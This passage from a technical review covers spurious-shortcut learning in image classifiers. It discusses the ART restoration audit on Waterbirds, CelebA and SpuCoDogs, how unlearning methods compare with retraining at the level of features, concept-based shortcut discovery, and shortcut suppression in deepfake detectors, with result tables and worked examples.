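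A head's prediction will flip at some β if the head gives the background any positive weight, and will never flip if it gives the background none. Lu and Ji chose β = 2 because it makes differences between methods easy to measure, so the size of a drop is meaningful only when compared with other models at the same setting.

The correction in step 2 can also hide a shortcut. In biased data, the line between the class means partly reflects the background, and in the example it runs along (1, 1.8). At ρ = 1, the restoring direction is at right angles to this line, so moving along it wouldn't change the score even from a heavily biased head with weights (1, 1.8). At the default of ρ = 0.5, the score of the waterbird on land would rise instead of falling. The overlap may be smaller with 2,048 features, but the results on CelebA follow the same pattern, with an average drop in worst-group accuracy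 of 38.7 points at ρ = 0, 32.2 at 0.5 and 1.9 at 1.

### Which methods leave a restorable shortcut

Lu and Ji audited ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and averaged the results over five runs. "Balanced retraining" starts again from the ImageNet weights and trains on group-balanced data. The audit also includes three other unlearning methods that Lu and Ji adapted in the same way as A-NegGrad+. A-SCRUB also keeps the network's predictions close to those of a teacher model, A-SalUn updates only the weights that matter most to the association, and A-SSD shrinks those weights.

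As on SpuCoDogs, probe accuracy was nearly the same for these models as for ERM. Within each class, linear probes predicted the background on Waterbirds with 84.6% accuracy on average, compared with 85.0% for ERM, and gender on CelebA with 77.4%, compared with 77.6%. The next table shows results before and after restoration, with the values after restoration calculated from the reported changes. Shortcut errors are again measured on the images that break the correlation.

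| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, shortcut errors | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, shortcut errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.8% → 4.5% | 53.2% → 89.1% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 13.6% → 30.8% |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% → 47.3% | 17.3% → 10.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 15.3% → 25.1% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 26.0% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 16.6% → 28.9% |
| DFR | 81.3% → 72.1% | 17.2% → 55.4% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 15.3% → 30.9% |
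| Just Train Twice | 30.3% → 23.2% | 47.8% → 65.8% | 78.5% → 51.7% | 10.8% → 29.2% |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 49.6% → 86.6% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 17.4% → 36.4% |
| A-SCRUB | 28.3% → 8.4% | 48.2% → 86.6% | 57.2% → 24.4% | 13.7% → 33.5% |
| A-SalUn | 20.6% → 7.8% | 34.3% → 73.7% | 82.8% → 53.9% | 16.7% → 34.4% |
| A-SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 32.8% → 75.4% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 18.3% → 39.7% |

Only balanced retraining keeps its worst-group accuracy nearly unchanged on both datasets, losing 2.2 points on SpuCoDogs. The unlearning methods do worst overall. On CelebA, A-SSD starts within two points of group DRO but loses twice as much. DFR and group DRO both lose about 24 points on CelebA, as much as ERM, so Lu and Ji's view that these two methods are closer to a state in which the head no longer uses the shortcut doesn't hold there.

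The figures for DFR also contain an error. In a two-class task, every mistake on an image that breaks the correlation is a shortcut error, so the rate of shortcut errors can't exceed 100% minus the worst-group accuracy. DFR's values on Waterbirds after restoration, 72.1% and 55.4%, violate this limit. Its values on SpuCoDogs after restoration also violate it, as do Just Train Twice's values on SpuCoDogs even before restoration. ART's conclusion about DFR is therefore uncertain.

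A drop in worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show that the shortcut has returned. When Lu and Ji amplified the direction between the classes instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 18 to 28 points, about as much as with ART, but shortcut errors changed by at most 2.5 points. ART raised shortcut errors by 18 to 36 points on average. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the head's weights.

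ART also works with more than two classes. Lu and Ji added date stamps to photographs of skin lesions, adding them more often to melanomas than to other lesions. After restoration, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell by 31.8 points, the largest drop they report on this dataset, while balanced retraining stayed largely stable.

### Effects that real images may never produce

A positive result shows that the original head still responds to the restoring direction, and that a large enough change along it causes shortcut errors. It isn't evidence that deployment will cause such a change. In the worked example, β = 2 gives the background a value of −9.6, while real backgrounds always have a value of ±2. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of only 4.2 points at β = 0.25.

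ART also chooses its direction using each test image's true label, which no deployed system has. With predicted labels instead, shortcut errors on Waterbirds rose by an average of 23.0 points, down from 35.5.

Other methods that edit a network's features face the same problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of edit produce features outside the natural range. They call this harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Whether the difference matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

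Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an edit can produce the expected output through the wrong mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes their toy network, which stores an input x as the features (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃. Normally the output comes entirely from the third feature. Replacing the features' component along (1, 1, 0) with the component from an input larger by 1 adds (½, ½, 0) to the features and raises the output by 1, as if the input had changed. But the whole effect comes through the second feature, which is zero for every real input.

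ART is less prone to this illusion because it takes its direction from differences between real groups instead of searching for one that changes the output, and because a linear head has no hidden layers to activate. The main concern is how far ART moves the features. In a deeper network, it is much harder to tell whether an edit worked for the right reason, because nobody knows the true mechanism to compare it with, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out.

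### When the head trains again

Updating the head can also bring a shortcut back. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, consider two models that make the same predictions from different features. They prove that the predictions stay equal after every one-example gradient step on the heads only if the feature inner products φ(x_i)·φ(x_j) are the same in both models for all pairs of inputs.

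For example, two models can both have head weights of (1, 0), while one extractor outputs the bird and the background and the other outputs only the bird. Their predictions are identical, and ART with ρ = 0 finds nothing in either. If both heads are then trained for one step on a waterbird on water, with a learning rate of 2, the first head's weights become (1.54, 1.08). The first model now misclassifies a waterbird on land, with a score of −0.61, while the second classifies it correctly, with a score of 1.54. Deng and colleagues test for this weakness by fitting a new head to biased data.

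Dolgova and colleagues also ask what features an unlearned model should have. The usual standard is a network retrained without the deleted examples. Their model of this process is

f = a·s + ½(u·z)² − ½(v·z)²

where s is a shortcut that always agrees with the label and z contains two numbers. In the examples to be kept, the product of these numbers has the same sign as the label. In a fraction ε, which will be deleted, it has the opposite sign. The inputs are scaled so that the two signals cancel in the full dataset, and ordinary training learns only the shortcut.

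For any ε above zero, retraining on the remaining examples eventually makes the product dominate, and the shortcut's relative strength approaches zero even though it still predicts every label. The shortcut's weight a grows by addition, while u and v grow exponentially. Unlearning may therefore have to teach a network a feature it never had, as well as remove an old one.

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, and its formulas imply that the training needed can be impractically long. If the shortcut's size and the starting size of u and v are both 1, and 5% of the data is deleted, the two features contribute equally to the prediction only after more than 10⁶⁰ units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). The shortcut alone gives 99% confidence after about 100 units. With 40% deleted, the two features contribute equally after a few hundred units.

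The network's design also favours the product, because only the product's weights grow exponentially. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network, the spurious weight also grows exponentially and dominates at first. The prediction that retraining drops the shortcut is therefore specific to the first network.

Two unlearning methods fail in the model for different reasons. Training on random labels for the deleted examples leaves the shortcut (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the product, or 9.5 times at ε = 5%, however long training continues. Fine-tuning on the kept examples at the same time doesn't change this ratio. Gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the deleted examples, reaches the same balance as retraining but can take almost as long as retraining does.

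Dolgova and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and applied eight unlearning methods to a small vision transformer. They measured the share of the retrained networks' features, weighted by strength, that had no close match in the unlearned networks. For this comparison, they treated features as patterns of response across images and used 20 training runs per method. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy on Flowers after fitting a new head to the frozen features.

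| Model | Missing features | Accuracy on Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes | 0.000 | 90.3% |
| Original network | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the kept data | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Models missing more features generally transferred worse, with exceptions such as NegGrad+. Representation Unlearning came closest to retraining on the standard measures, within 3 points on each, but its features for images of the deleted classes differed most from those learned by retraining. Adding the missing features back to networks unlearned with SalUn recovered most of the lost accuracy on new tasks, while adding random features did not.

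In one experiment on a natural shortcut, Dolgova and colleagues deleted pictures of marine animals with blue borders and plants with green borders, which made up 4.64% of the training set. They again found differences between unlearned and retrained features. They compared only features and later accuracy, so the results don't show whether predictions still followed the border color.

### From audit to repair

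To repair the A-NegGrad+ models, Lu and Ji froze the extractor and fitted a new head to both the original features and those restored by ART. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2% on ordinary features and from 34.4% to 74.8% on restored ones. On CelebA, accuracy on restored features rose from 46.1% to 71.1%, but accuracy on ordinary features fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. The new heads were trained on the same kind of change that the test applies, so they may be less resistant to other kinds.

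ART needs to know the spurious feature in advance. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for unknown ones in a frozen network, using only class labels on held-out images:

1. For each class, cut patches from the images that the model assigns to it. Factorize their features into about ten non-negative vectors, called concepts, such as open water or bird plumage.
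2. For each misclassified image, change the features by one large gradient step towards the correct label.
3. Score each concept by how often this step adds it to images that the model wrongly left out of the class, and removes it from images that the model wrongly included.
4. At test time, subtract every concept that scores above 0.55, and rescale the features to their original length.

If the model mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the bird concept should already be present, so the gradient step mainly adds the water concept. The bird concept must be present for this to work, because the gradient alone doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones. With two classes and a linear head, every step points along the same line, the difference between the head's rows. If a camouflaged bird failed to activate the bird concept, that concept would look spurious.

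This table compares worst-group accuracy after subtracting the selected concepts and after subtracting the same number of random ones.

| Dataset | Original model | Selected concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The gains of 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA require no training, but the results remain far below DFR's. Vitry and colleagues set the threshold of 0.55 partly on Waterbirds, using masks that show which pixels are background. CelebA is a cleaner test because they reused the Waterbirds settings there, but the result for random concepts varied by 17.9 points, too much for a firm comparison. The CelebA concepts mostly showed hair, lips and eyes and correlated only weakly with gender.

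On Colored MNIST, removing the selected concepts made the model worse, probably because they also contained information about the digit's shape. Even in a model trained without the color correlation, the method selected an average of 1.4 concepts as shortcuts, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, suspect that detectors of faked faces often learn the traces of particular forgery methods and then fail on new ones. They fit a linear probe that predicts which method produced an image, and decompose the probe's weight matrix into orthogonal directions. The few strongest directions form the shortcut subspace. ShortcutProbe also looks for such a subspace, but without labels for the shortcut.

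They suppress the subspace in two ways. During training, they reduce the part of the gradient that lies in it:

g_new = g − α·UUᵀg

where g is the gradient with respect to the features, the columns of U are the shortcut directions, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.7, 30% of that part remains. The other approach edits a finished detector. It switches off neurons that are strongly aligned with the shortcut subspace and also have an above-median influence on the decision between real and fake.

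The next table shows the AUROC of detectors trained on face reenactment, which transfers one person's expressions to another, and tested on edited faces. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Original | Gradient reduced | Neurons switched off | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.377 | 0.674 | 0.907 | 0.764 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.406 | 0.640 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.718 | 0.746 | 0.717 | 0.753 |
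| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.699 | 0.687 | 0.703 |

Switching off neurons greatly improves Xception's score but hardly changes the other networks' scores. Xception's original score was below chance, so just reversing its predictions would have given 0.623. Reducing the gradient helps all four networks in this test, by 0.03 to 0.30. Combining the two isn't always better, and for Xception it loses much of the gain from switching off neurons. The recommended settings come from results on forgery types absent from training, and someone preparing for unknown forgeries wouldn't have those results.

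Vitry and colleagues can search for a shortcut that nobody has named, but they need enough of the model's mistakes to analyze. Wang, Zhu and colleagues need a forgery-method label for every fake image, and they assume that whatever distinguishes these forgery methods won't transfer to new ones. Both groups judge success by accuracy under changed conditions, and neither tests whether the shortcut can be restored. Subtracting concepts or switching off neurons leaves the trained weights unchanged, so removing the edit brings back the original model with its shortcut.
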